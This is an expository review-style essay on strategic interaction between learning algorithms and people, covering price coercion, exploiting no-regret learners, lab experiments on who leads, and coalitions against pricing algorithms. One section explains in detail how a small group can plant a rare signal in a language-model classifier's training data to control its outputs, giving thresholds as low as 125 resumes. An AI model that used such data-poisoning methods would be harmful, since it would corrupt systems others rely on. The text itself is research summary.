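*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) changes this assumption by letting the fast seller keep its rule for many periods. The slow seller knows the rule but cares only about its profit in the current period, so the two can't sustain an ordinary cartel.

In their main example, both sellers have zero costs, and each sells

1 − 0.75 × (own price) + 0.5 × (rival's price).

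The fast seller's rule is to charge 1.93 if the slow seller charges 2.15. If the slow seller charges anything else, the fast seller immediately switches to its best response, which usually means undercutting. The table shows what happens with and without a speed advantage and a lasting commitment:

| What the fast seller has | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's profit | Slow seller's profit |
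|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lasting commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Speed only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |

The slow seller earns 0.76 if it accepts the fast seller's demand and charges 2.15. If it refuses, the best it can do is charge 1.14 and let the fast seller undercut it, which also earns it 0.76. The fast seller has chosen its demand so that the slow seller is just willing to accept, and it keeps all the extra profit. The fast seller earns more than the 1.00 that each would get in a cartel, where both would charge 2.00. In this example, buyers are worse off than under a cartel.

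A threat to undercut works only if the fast seller can carry it out before the slow seller changes its price again. The fast seller must also commit to not cutting its price once the slow seller charges 2.15, because cutting it to 1.38 would then raise its earnings from 1.21 to 1.44. A slow seller that expected this cut would never charge 2.15.

The slow seller doesn't have to know about the rule. Brown and MacKay also considered a seller that sees only its own prices and profits and moves its price in whichever direction has been more profitable. The fast seller then does well with a simpler rule, charging a fixed percentage of the slow seller's price. If the fast seller can react instantly, the best percentage in the example is about 92%. The slow seller finds that its profit rises as it raises its price, and settles at 1.73, while the fast seller charges 1.60. The slow seller earns a profit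 of 0.87 and the fast seller earns 1.07. In a simulation where the fast seller reacted less quickly, prices settled after about 20 periods.

This slow seller is like the users in the second section who compared costs after the learner had reacted. The profits it compares already include its rival's response.

The price data on the five retailers can't show whether such coercion takes place, because the slow seller charges more than the fast one whether the fast seller coerces or merely follows.

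### Exploiting a side that learns from its history

A population that learns by trial and error may be more open to exploitation than one that follows a fixed response rule. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much a player who plans ahead (the *optimizer*) can gain against an opponent that uses a no-regret algorithm. The optimizer could be a model's developer and the opponent its users, or the reverse.

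If the optimizer knows the opponent's payoffs and the opponent has no redundant actions, the optimizer can get at least the payoff it would get as a Stackelberg leader, known as its *Stackelberg value*, or come as close to that value as it likes. To do this, the optimizer only has to repeat an action very close to the leader's choice in every round, because a no-regret opponent that keeps facing the same action will learn to give its best response.

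Sometimes the optimizer can do better than this. In the following example, adapted from Deng and colleagues, the optimizer chooses the row and the opponent chooses the column. Each cell gives the optimizer's payoff and then the opponent's, and higher numbers are better.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer would benefit from playing Bottom while the opponent plays Right. But the opponent's best response to Bottom is Middle, and no fixed mixture of Top and Bottom earns a leader more than 0.

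Suppose the two play 1,000 rounds and the opponent always chooses the column that would have earned it the most so far. The optimizer plays Top for the first 500 rounds, and the opponent learns to play Left. By then, Left would have earned the opponent 50, Right 0 and Middle −500. The optimizer now switches to Bottom. Left loses the opponent 1 per round, so after 50 rounds its total has fallen to 0 and the opponent switches to Right. Middle would now be the better choice, but its total starts from −500 and doesn't catch up with Right's until the last round. The opponent therefore plays Right for 450 rounds, and the optimizer earns 900, an average of 0.9 per round.

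Deng and colleagues proved that this works against any *mean-based* algorithm, which is one that rarely chooses an action whose total past payoff is clearly below the best action's. Several of the most common no-regret algorithms are mean-based.

The opponent in the example has no regret in the ordinary sense. It earned 0 in total, and no single column would have earned it more. But in the 450 rounds when it played Right, it could have earned 450 by playing Middle. *Swap regret* measures losses of this kind. For each action, it compares what the player earned in the rounds when it used that action with what the best alternative would have earned in those same rounds.

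If the opponent's average swap regret approaches zero, the optimizer can't get more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. With no swap regret, Right must have been about the best response to the optimizer's mixture of actions in the rounds where the opponent played Right. A leader who committed to that mixture could have got the same payoff, and by definition no leader gets more than the Stackelberg value. The same is true of the opponent's other actions.

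A learner that retrains often may still react slowly, and users who anticipate its response can exploit the delay, much as mean-based players can be exploited. In the running game, suppose the learner retrains every round on all the data it has ever collected, so that supply equals the average of past demand. Users who always ask for 2 have an average cost of −1, as in the population-led outcome. If they instead ask for 2.6 in the first half of the rounds and 1.7 in the second, their average cost falls to −1.076, because the old data keep supply high after they reduce their requests. The learner's average loss rises from 0.600 to 0.746. If the learner used only the latest round's data, users could not get below −1 in the long run.

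Low swap regret gives a learner only limited protection from an optimizer. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, showed that the optimizer's advantage can take a very long time to disappear in some games, and noted that players with private information need a stronger condition. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, proved that an optimizer may be able to manipulate a group of players even if each of them has no swap regret. They designed algorithms that prevent such manipulation when everyone in the group uses them, but these algorithms have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also proved that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithms can prevent it in general.

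However, having more opponents doesn't always help the optimizer. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret opponents in which the optimizer gets less than its Stackelberg value.

### What a leader has to know

The optimizer in these results knows its opponent's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, studied an optimizer that has to discover them during play. They constructed two games that differ only in the opponent's payoffs. Whatever method the optimizer uses, the opponent has a no-regret algorithm that keeps the optimizer below its Stackelberg value in one of the games, by an amount per round that never shrinks. A no-regret player can make some moves that reduce its payoff, as long as the average loss per round approaches zero, and this gives the opponent enough freedom to hide its payoffs from the optimizer.

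The optimizer can succeed if it knows more about how its opponent learns. Zhang and colleagues give two such cases. In one, the opponent has only two actions and always shifts towards a higher payoff. In the other, it uses a standard gradient method with known step sizes. The optimizer can then use a small share of the rounds to estimate the opponent's payoffs and repeat an action close to the leader's choice in the rest. It leaves a small safety margin so that an error in its estimate doesn't change the opponent's response.

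The opponent's learning algorithm also affects how long this takes. According to *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), an optimizer can get close to its Stackelberg value against any no-swap-regret opponent in a number of rounds polynomial in the number of actions, but it needs exponentially many rounds against some mean-based opponents. Low swap regret therefore limits what an optimizer can gain but also makes that limit easier to reach.

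If both sides plan ahead, better information doesn't always secure the leader's payoff. As the third section described, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed that a partly informed player may be unable to get its Stackelberg value from a fully informed one. They also proved that the fully informed player gets its own Stackelberg value in at least one equilibrium of every game. But when neither side is fully informed, the better-informed player sometimes misses its Stackelberg value while the other player gets its own, because the player who starts with less information may learn the rest faster.

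### Why hiding the rule can backfire

Even if a learner keeps its model secret to avoid manipulation, people can still respond to what they know of earlier models, as when college applicants look up past admission cutoffs. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied people who can't see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of past ones. The most recent of these has the largest weight, and each earlier one has γ times the weight of the one that came after it.

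Shao and colleagues found that secrecy can greatly increase the number of mistakes the learner makes in the worst case. Two factors contribute to the increase. One is 1/(1 − γ), which measures how long people's memories are, and the other is the largest number of original profiles that people can alter to look like the same profile. They proved that the increase is at most the product of these factors, up to logarithmic terms. They also proved that a learner that doesn't randomize can't avoid the first factor for some values of γ and can't avoid the second for others.

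If γ is 0.9, the first factor is 10. A new classifier then has about a tenth of the weight after one round and needs seven rounds to get more than half. Until then, people mostly respond to models that the learner no longer uses.

The second factor comes from people's wrong guesses about the classifier. The usual assumption is that people who can see the classifier and have no way to pass leave their features alone, so the learner receives their true features. People who have to guess may change their features even though it doesn't help them. The learner then receives an altered profile that could have come from any of several originals.

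The extra mistakes occur while the learner is looking for a good classifier. Shao and colleagues assume that a perfect one exists, and a learner that used it in every round would make no mistakes even if it kept the classifier secret. They also assume that people try just as hard to pass when they can't see the classifier. If secrecy discouraged people from gaming it at all, the learner might still benefit.

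### Leading through reputation

A patient player can become a leader even if nothing binds it to its choice. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied a long-run player who faces a new opponent in every round. Each opponent knows what happened before but cares only about the current round. Opponents also believe there is some chance, perhaps very small, that the long-run player is committed to always choosing the leader's action. Levine and Fudenberg proved that in every Nash equilibrium, a sufficiently patient long-run player gets at least close to its payoff as a leader.

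The argument is that opponents can be surprised only a limited number of times. Suppose they start with a 1% belief that the long-run player is committed to the leader's action, and will respond as followers if they think that action is at least 80% likely. Each time they think it less likely than that and then see it played, their belief in the commitment grows by a factor of at least 1/0.8 = 1.25. Since the belief can't exceed 100%, this can happen at most 20 times. If the long-run player weights each round at 99% of the one before, 20 rounds make up at most 18% of its total payoff, and if it weights them at 99.9%, at most 2%.

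This result depends on the small chance of commitment. In *Reputation*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Manea explains that if everyone knows no committed type exists, a patient player may end up with any of a wide range of payoffs, including ones far below the leader's.

In this model, the long-run player acts exactly as often as its opponents. It leads because only it cares about later rounds, so it is willing to keep choosing the leader's action until its opponents expect it.

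Building a reputation for a response rule is harder. Levine and Fudenberg warn that their result needs changes if the two sides don't act simultaneously, because opponents may be unable to tell strategies apart. In the running game, the rule θ = 3 − 5μ and the policy of matching demand both give users 0.5 if they ask for 0.5, so the learner can show that it follows the rule only when users ask for something else. If they ask for 1, enforcing the rule gives the learner a loss of 4.8 in that round. Enforcing the milder rule, under which it supplies nothing unless users ask for 0.6, would give it a loss of 0.8.

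## Do people take the lead against a fast-adapting machine?

In laboratory games, people reach the leader's outcome if the machine they face adapts fast enough. They can reach it by trial and error, without knowing that the machine is reacting to them. But a machine can take the lead back by adjusting its response rule instead of its individual actions.

The main evidence comes from three experiments that Chasnov and colleagues described in a 2023 preprint and published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025.

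### The task

Each experiment had 20 participants, recruited online, who played one at a time. They moved a cursor left or right to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar's height showed the person's current cost, which depended on the cursor's position h and on the machine's action m. The person couldn't see m. The costs were

Person: ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

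Machine: ½m² + h² − hm

The cursor could move between −1 and 1. The person's best response is h = m/3 − 2/15 and the machine's is m = h. The best outcome for the person is h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, while the best outcome under the machine's objective is for both to be 0, so their objectives are neither the same nor exactly opposed.

| Outcome | Person h | Machine m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
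| Nash equilibrium | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Person-led Stackelberg | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Machine-led Stackelberg | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The preprint doesn't include the machine-led row, but it follows from the two cost functions.

### Changing the machine's speed

In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent. It updated its action sixty times a second, each time closing a share α of the gap between that action and the cursor. Chasnov and colleagues tested seven values of this rate: 0, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Each person played at every rate twice, in random order, for 40 seconds at a time. At rate 0 the machine stayed at its Nash action of −0.2, and at rate 1 it copied the cursor immediately.

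People's actions moved from the Nash equilibrium at the machine's slowest adaptation rate (0) to the person-led Stackelberg equilibrium at its fastest (1). Their average position, inferred from the test results, was about −0.18 at rate 0 and 0.19 at rate 1. At rate 0, this average differed significantly from the Stackelberg value but not from the Nash value (P = 0.20). At rate 1, the reverse was true (P = 0.49 for the comparison with the Stackelberg value).

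This doesn't show that people work out how a machine will react. At the fastest rate m always equals h, so the person's cost is simply

0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096,

which is lowest at h = 0.2. Anyone who moves the cursor around and watches the bar can find this point, even if they think they are playing alone. People led only in the sense that they reached the leader's outcome.

The result at rate 0 shows even less. The machine was fixed at −0.2, and the person's best response to −0.2 is also −0.2, so people only had to minimize their own cost to reach the Nash equilibrium. A slow machine that accounted for their response would have held its action at −0.08. People would then have moved to −0.16, and both sides would have had lower costs than at the Nash equilibrium. None of the seven conditions tested such a machine.

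### How soon people judge an action

The 2024 study by Isa and colleagues, from the same laboratory, extended the game to two dimensions. It had three versions, in which the person, the AI or both controlled two numbers instead of one. Each version had 30 participants, who tried to keep a circle small in 25-second trials. The AI adapted at one of five rates: 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. In each dimension, the person's Nash action was −0.25 and their Stackelberg action was 0.25.

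The results at the three middle rates suggest how long people waited before judging an action. The table is for the version in which both sides controlled two numbers, and assumes the AI updated 60 times a second, as it did in the earlier experiment.

| AI's rate | Time to close half the gap | Share of reaction after one second | Where people settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 11.5 seconds | 6% | Near Nash |
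| 0.01 | 1.1 seconds | 45% | Near 0, halfway between |
| 0.1 | 0.1 seconds | Over 99% | Near Stackelberg |

In this game, people who count 45% of the AI's reaction should settle at almost exactly 0. All three results are therefore what one would expect if people compared costs about a second after each move. The one-second figure is a rough estimate, since people may not have used a fixed window at all. But it suggests that for people to lead, the machine has to react before they judge the move they have just made, even if it isn't faster than them in general.

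The AI did best at the rate of 0.01, where its cost was close to zero. Isa and colleagues had placed the two equilibria on opposite sides of the AI's optimum, so people who stopped halfway between them were close to that optimum. In a game with a different layout, a moderate speed might not have this advantage.

### Showing people the cost of nearby actions

Isa and colleagues also tested a more informative display with another 30 people, who saw a grid of 49 shaded dots around their cursor instead of a circle. Each dot showed what their cost would be at that position if the AI's action didn't change. Outcomes still moved from Nash towards Stackelberg as the AI got faster, but people generally ended up closer to Nash than with the circle. At the rate of 0.01, their cost went up.

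The display gave people the information that a myopic player uses, because the dots left out how the AI would respond to a move. At the Stackelberg equilibrium, the dots on the Nash side therefore looked better. The dots were a good short-term guide against a slow AI, but against a fast one, a lighter dot changed color when the person moved to it. Isa and colleagues suggest that people then stopped relying on the grid and watched only the color at their cursor, which would explain why they still came close to the Stackelberg equilibrium at high speeds.

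The shift may also be due to a difference in sampling rate. The experiment with the circle recorded 60 samples a second, and the one with the grid recorded 24. If the AI updated once per sample in both, it was 2.5 times slower in real time when people used the grid. At the rate of 0.01, 21% of its reaction would then arrive within a second, compared with 45% when people used the circle. The slower reaction alone would move people from 0 to about −0.13, halfway back to Nash. A fair test of the display would need the same update frequency in both conditions.

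### A machine that estimates how people respond

In the second experiment by Chasnov and colleagues, the machine followed a response rule, m = Lh, and tried to improve the slope L by learning how people respond. It started with m = h, then ran pairs of 20-second trials, adding a small constant to its action in one trial of each pair. It compared the two trials to estimate how much people moved the cursor when its action changed.

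According to the theory, people facing the rule m = h lower h by 0.2 for each unit the machine's action rises. The machine's best rule, given this response, is m = 1.17h. But people respond differently to the new rule, so the machine has to estimate their response again. It then moves to m = 1.26h, and further rounds take it towards m = 1.35h.

This process ends at a *consistent conjectural variations equilibrium*. A *conjecture* is a belief about how the other side's action will change in response to one's own. At this equilibrium, each side does the best it can given its conjecture, and both conjectures are correct.

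The equilibrium is at h = 0.276 and m = 0.373. The person's cost is 0.060, compared with 0.080 when leading against a machine that copies the cursor. The machine's cost more than doubles, from 0.020 to 0.043. The machine is no longer myopic about actions, but it is still myopic about rules, because at each step it treats people's current way of responding as fixed even though a new rule will change it. People want a high m, and each new rule gives them a higher m for the same cursor movement.

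After ten rounds, the slopes of both sides' responses differed significantly from those at the person-led Stackelberg equilibrium, but not from those at the new equilibrium. Their actions had moved only part of the way, about two thirds of the distance for people and three quarters for the machine, judging from the test results. The main text describes the shift in actions as not significant, but in the exact tests in the supplement, the final actions differed significantly from both equilibria.

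### A machine that adjusts its rule

The machine in the third experiment adjusted its rule by *policy gradient*. It used one slope L for a trial and a slightly different slope for the next, compared its own costs in the two trials, and moved L in the direction that lowered them. The machine reacted to the cursor instantly but kept each rule for a whole 20-second trial, so people had time to respond to the rule before the machine evaluated it.

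The best slope for the machine is L = 5/11, or about 0.45. If the machine follows the cursor by only this much, people lose more by moving right than they gain from the higher m, and moving left is no better. Their best choice is h = 0, which makes the machine's action 0 too, and this pair of actions is the machine's optimum.

People's average position moved from about 0.17 in the first round to 0.04 in the last, and the machine's cost fell from about 0.019 to 0.004. The final actions differed significantly from the person-led Stackelberg equilibrium but not from the machine's optimum (P = 0.07 for people and 0.06 for the machine). The machine's slope still differed significantly from 5/11. The preprint reports 20 participants for this experiment, but its test results are consistent with only 10 observations. With so few, a small remaining gap from the optimum would be hard to detect.

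The machine's gain left people worse off only compared with the outcome where they lead. At the machine's optimum, a person's cost is 0.096, which is 20% higher than when people lead but a third lower than at the Nash equilibrium.

The same calculation helps explain why the AI in the study by Isa and colleagues did best at a moderate speed. People have the same incentive whether the machine follows the cursor by only 45% or will follow it all the way but has covered only 45% of the distance when they judge the result. The 45% rule is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how soon people judge their actions.

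Chasnov and colleagues repeated the third experiment with a different starting slope and with nine different locations for the machine's optimum. They also repeated all three experiments with non-quadratic cost functions, with 20 people in each. The outcomes moved in the predicted direction every time.

A machine can also use a response rule to help people. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) tests a machine designed to minimize a person's cost function without knowing it. The machine first holds its action still and measures where the person settles. Then it lets its action follow the cursor, so that the person can push it in the direction they prefer, and uses the result as its next starting point.

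In the simplest version, the person's cost was ½h² + ½m². Suppose the machine starts at m = 0.6. While it stays there, the person does best with h = 0. When it follows the cursor, so that m = 0.6 + h, the person does best with h = −0.3, which brings m down to 0.3. The machine starts the next round from 0.3, and its error halves each round. In experiments with 140 people, the machine's estimates consistently approached the person's optimum. The experiments by Chasnov and colleagues used a similar rule against people's interests, so the outcome for people depends on the machine's objective as well as on who leads.

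### Do people look ahead?

People need more patience to lead when they play in rounds, because the machine doesn't react until the next round. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) paired people with computers that each used one of five learning methods, without telling them which. Each pair played a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

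Leading in this game means accepting a lower profit at first. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production is free. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm raises its output to 6, it earns 12 at first. A rival that best responds will then cut its output to 3, and the first firm earns 18 from then on.

Dürsch and colleagues found that people often tried to influence the computer in this forward-looking way, and that they could exploit every learning method except imitation. The example suggests why imitation was the exception, since a rival that copies the more profitable firm would match an output of 6, and the price would fall to zero.

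Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi, in *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, also found signs of anticipation. They had 64 people play a repeated game against each other and 76 play against two learning algorithms. Among the people playing each other, most players' choices were best explained by a model in which players consider how their own past actions influence their opponent. Simpler models fitted about a third better.

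The game itself favored one side. Each player should choose one of their two actions a third of the time, but for the disadvantaged player that action has the highest possible payoff. In the first block of the human pairings, disadvantaged players chose it 48% of the time, and only 15% of them outscored their opponents over the whole experiment. Griessinger and colleagues call the favored player an adaptive leader, but in the game theory sense that player is closer to a follower, because they gain by responding to an opponent whose choices are easy to predict.

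People may even plan around a machine's reaction when it can no longer react. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants could take two boxes or only the second, after hearing that an AI had already predicted their choice. The second box contained $3 if the AI had predicted that they would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Since the prediction was already made, taking both boxes could only add to their reward. Some people still took only the second box and gave up a guaranteed reward, as if the AI's prediction depended on what they were about to do.

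### How far the results carry

No outside group appears to have repeated the experiments by Chasnov and colleagues, and related work is hard to compare with theirs. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009), pairs of people playing physical versions of two games mostly reached Nash equilibria. But one of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, where a leader would choose the Nash action anyway, so that result can't show whether anyone led. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (2026), 20 people worked with a robot that estimated their costs while helping them move their wrists. For a typical participant, the robot's estimates settled within about 20 seconds at an apparent Nash equilibrium. The study aimed to see how consistent these equilibria were, not to vary the robot's speed.

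The cursor task also makes the best response unusually easy to find, because the quadratic costs have a single lowest point and people could see their cost change many times a second. Users of real systems often have to guess what affects their results. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) reports a user study in which people's responses to an AI decision assistant were biased rather than fully rational. Its theory shows that such biases can help or harm the firm that uses the model.

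People in the cursor task couldn't see the machine's action or its cost, so they couldn't tell whether its rule was fair. Whether people can judge fairness may matter a great deal when a machine leads through a response rule. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2022) reanalyzed an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against either a generous or an extortionate program, without knowing their opponent was a program. People would have earned the most against either program by cooperating in every round, but against the extortionate one this would also have produced the most unequal result. The paper concludes that self-interest alone can't fully explain how people adapt.

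In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), people knew they were playing an AI and exchanged messages with it. They cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people, but less often with selfish agents. People who notice that a machine is steering them may therefore refuse to follow, even when refusing leaves them worse off.

The difference in speed was also far larger than in most interactions with AI. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), people needed 5.4 rounds on average to recover after an opponent changed its strategy, and language models needed 3.7. At that speed, the models were still adapting when people made their next move.

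If people do judge an action within about a second, they may have no reason to lead a machine that takes months to react, even if their own habits change more slowly than the machine does. To lead it, they would have to connect a change in the machine with something they did long before. The machine in the cursor task also reacted to only one person, so each participant could see the full effect of their own choices.

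## Can a large population lead when no single member matters?

The previous sections mostly treated the population as a single player. But a user of an AI assistant usually shares the model with many others, and the model barely responds to any one of them. Users who act independently therefore end up at the Nash equilibrium, even if they all anticipate how the model will respond. A large population can lead only if enough of its members act together, or if the model responds to each person separately.

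### Many people who each look ahead

Suppose that N people use the assistant in the running game. Person i asks for μᵢ and has a cost of ½μᵢ² − μᵢ − 0.25μᵢθ. The learner is fast and supplies the same θ to everyone, so its best response is the average request. If one person asks for one more unit, supply rises by 1/N. A person who takes this into account has the total derivative

(μᵢ − 1 − 0.25θ) − 0.25μᵢ × 1/N.

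Everyone is in the same position, so they all ask for the same amount, and θ equals that amount. Setting the derivative to zero gives

μ = b/(1 − κ − κ/N) = 1/(0.75 − 0.25/N).

| Number of people | Demand and supply | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | −1.000 |
| 2 | 1.600 | −0.960 |
| 10 | 1.379 | −0.904 |
| 100 | 1.338 | −0.890 |
| No limit | 1.333 | −0.889 |

The people in the last row are acting rationally. They would all be better off if everybody asked for 2, but anyone who asks for more bears the whole burden of asking and shares the extra supply with everyone else. Zrnic and colleagues describe the population by one aggregate action and assume that this aggregate learns to lead, which is a much stronger assumption than individual rationality.

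### Coalitions and free-riders

Now suppose that half of a very large population forms a coalition. Its members all make the same request, μ_c, and choose it to minimize their own cost. The other half act independently and ask for 1 + 0.25θ. If every member asks for one more unit, supply rises by half a unit, so the coalition's best request satisfies

μ_c − 1 − 0.25θ − 0.25μ_c × 0.5 = 0,

which gives μ_c = (1 + 0.25θ)/0.875. Supply is the average of the two halves' requests:

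θ = ½(1 + 0.25θ)(1/0.875 + 1) = 1.071(1 + 0.25θ).

The solution is θ = 1.463, between the Nash value of 1.333 and the population-led value of 2. Members ask for 1.561 and non-members for 1.366. This coalition takes non-members' requests as given. If it also anticipated that higher supply would lead non-members to ask for more, supply would reach 1.486.

The same calculation works for coalitions of other sizes:

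| Share in the coalition | Supply θ | Cost to a member | Cost to a non-member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.338 | −0.890 | −0.890 |
| 25% | 1.363 | −0.895 | −0.899 |
| 50% | 1.463 | −0.914 | −0.933 |
| 75% | 1.660 | −0.948 | −1.001 |
| 100% | 2.000 | −1.000 | −1.125 |

The last entry is how much a single person loses by leaving a coalition of everybody. Non-members always do at least as well as members, because they benefit from the higher supply without having to ask for more than suits them. With half the population in the coalition, members gain 0.025 compared with the Nash equilibrium and non-members gain 0.044. A member who leaves hardly changes supply, so members gain by leaving, and they gain more the larger the coalition is.

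Very small populations can avoid this problem because each person's departure has a noticeable effect. If one of three people leaves and the other two adjust their request, the leaver's cost rises from −1 to −0.986, so staying is better. With four people, the leaver's cost falls to −1.008, so the full coalition breaks up.

### How a small group can change a model

A 10% coalition achieves almost nothing in the running game because the learner responds to an average. Other models are easier for a small group to influence. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, studied groups who coordinate changes to their own data so that a firm's model learns what they want it to. For example, freelancers might put an unusual symbol in their resumes so that a platform's model associates it with a certain skill.

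The firm in their basic model picks the most common label for each combination of features. Members of the group, who make up a share α of the population, add the signal to their data and change their label to the target. Let ξ be the share of people whose data would contain the signal anyway. Among those people, let Δ be the largest amount by which any other label is more likely than the target. If everyone then adds the signal to their data, the share who get the target label is at least

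1 − Δξ(1 − α)/α.

If the signal occurs naturally in one resume in a thousand and Δ is 1, its highest possible value, a group of 1% is guaranteed a success rate of 90%. The group only has to outnumber the few other people whose data contain the signal, not the rest of the population.

People often can't change their labels. In a second strategy, only members who already have the target label add the signal. If every kind of resume has at least a probability p of carrying that label, the guarantee becomes

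1 − ξ(1 − p)/(pα).

With p = 0.1 and the same signal, the group now needs 9% of the population for a 90% success rate.

Hardt and colleagues tested both strategies on nearly 30,000 resumes from a platform for freelancers. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to recognize ten skills. The signal was a rare dash inserted every 20 words. When the group changed both text and labels, it consistently controlled the model's output with less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 resumes. When it changed only the text, it needed about 10% of the resumes that already had the target label, or 1% to 5% of all resumes. The model then included the target among its predicted skills but didn't reliably rank it first. Training the model longer made it easier to influence, as the theory predicts, because a model that fits its data more closely also learns the planted pattern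 better.

In game theory terms, the group leads because it anticipates how the firm will train, while the firm fits whatever data it receives. A firm that anticipated such groups could search for planted signals and remove them, and the guarantees don't cover that case.

Another strategy from the same paper requires the group to act as often as the firm updates its model. If the firm trains the model in small steps and the group can see each one, the group can respond to every step with new data and steer the model towards a target of its choice, though only under certain conditions.

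### Why people would join

In the resume example, members can add a dash with almost no effort. They may have to give up much more to influence a learner that responds to an average. If a tenth of the users in the running game wanted to raise supply to 2, the others would ask for 1.5, so each member would have to ask for 6.5. Each member's cost would then be 11.4, compared with −0.889 at the Nash equilibrium. A small group can move this learner, but its members would be far better off not doing so.

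Hardt and colleagues give a simple condition for when joining is worthwhile. Suppose that a group of size α brings its members a benefit S(α), that membership costs c, and that non-members get a share γ of the benefit for free. People will join if S(α) − c is more than γS(α), or in other words if

S(α) > c/(1 − γ).

With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the benefit has to exceed 0.2. Once the group is large enough for the benefit to pass that threshold, everyone else has a reason to join too, so somebody may only need to subsidize the first members. But as γ approaches 1, the required benefit grows without limit. In the running game, non-members gain more than members, so no coalition in a large population becomes self-sustaining in this way.

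### Several groups at once

More recent work considers what groups can know and how they interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* assumes that the firm knows the exact data distribution. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) instead gives guarantees for finite samples, allowing for the errors a group makes when it estimates the rest of the population's behavior from its own members' data.

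In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) repeated the resume experiment with two groups, each with its own signal and target label. Groups that succeeded almost 100% of the time on their own could see their success rate fall to about 25% when both acted at once. Groups may interfere like this without knowing about each other, because they all change the weights of the same model.

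*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extended the guarantees to any number of groups. Wherever a group plants its signal, its data must outweigh the opposing data from other groups and everybody else. Another group helps if it pairs the signal with the same label and counts as opposition if it uses a different one. The guarantees held for classifiers trained on synthetic data and on US Census data.

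*Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies collective action under differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one person's data can affect the model. According to Battiloro and colleagues' summary of the result, such training can make collective action less successful.

The language models in the resume experiments were small classifiers, so the apparent thresholds, such as 125 resumes, are weak evidence of how many users it would take to change a general-purpose assistant.

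### Drivers who log off together

Ride-hailing drivers have formed coalitions of this kind against pricing algorithms. *Hands on the Wheel* (Möhlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) examines how Uber drivers respond to being managed by software. According to a University of Warwick release, the study drew on interviews with drivers in New York and London and 1,012 posts from an online drivers' forum. Some drivers there organized mass log-offs so that the apparent shortage would raise fares. One wrote, "Guys stay logged off until surge."

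Drivers at Reagan National Airport near Washington used the same method in 2019. A television report reproduced by the Platform Cooperativism Resource Library describes 120 to 150 drivers waiting in a parking lot and switching off their apps for a minute or two, several times a night. *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019) reports that, according to one driver, they did this five minutes before a plane landed and fares rose by $10 to $19. Uber said the practice was neither widespread nor allowed, and Lyft warned that drivers could lose their accounts.

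A driver who stays online while the others log off can take a customer at the higher fare, so these coalitions might seem as fragile as the one in the running game. Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, modeled the choice as a game between two drivers. Suppose that the base fare is $10 and that there are 1.2 customers on average. The fare rises when fewer drivers are online than there are customers, and reaches its maximum when nobody is. Drivers who have logged off come back in time to serve any customers who remain. Their expected earnings depend on the maximum surcharge:

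| What the drivers do | Surcharge of up to $5 | Surcharge of up to $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay online | $6.00 each | $6.00 each |
| One logs off | $10.83 for the one online, $2.17 for the other | $11.67 for the one online, $2.33 for the other |
| Both log off | $9.00 each | $12.00 each |

With the lower surcharge, each driver earns more by staying online whatever the other driver does, so the coalition fails. With the higher surcharge, each driver earns more by logging off if the other does too, so the coalition holds as long as the drivers trust each other. If demand is high enough, a driver earns more by logging off even if the other stays online.

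Schröder and colleagues also collected about 28 million price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas. They found price surges like those at Reagan National in several other places, including Warsaw, Montreal and Chicago. Prices alone can't prove that drivers caused these surges, because the number of drivers online isn't public.

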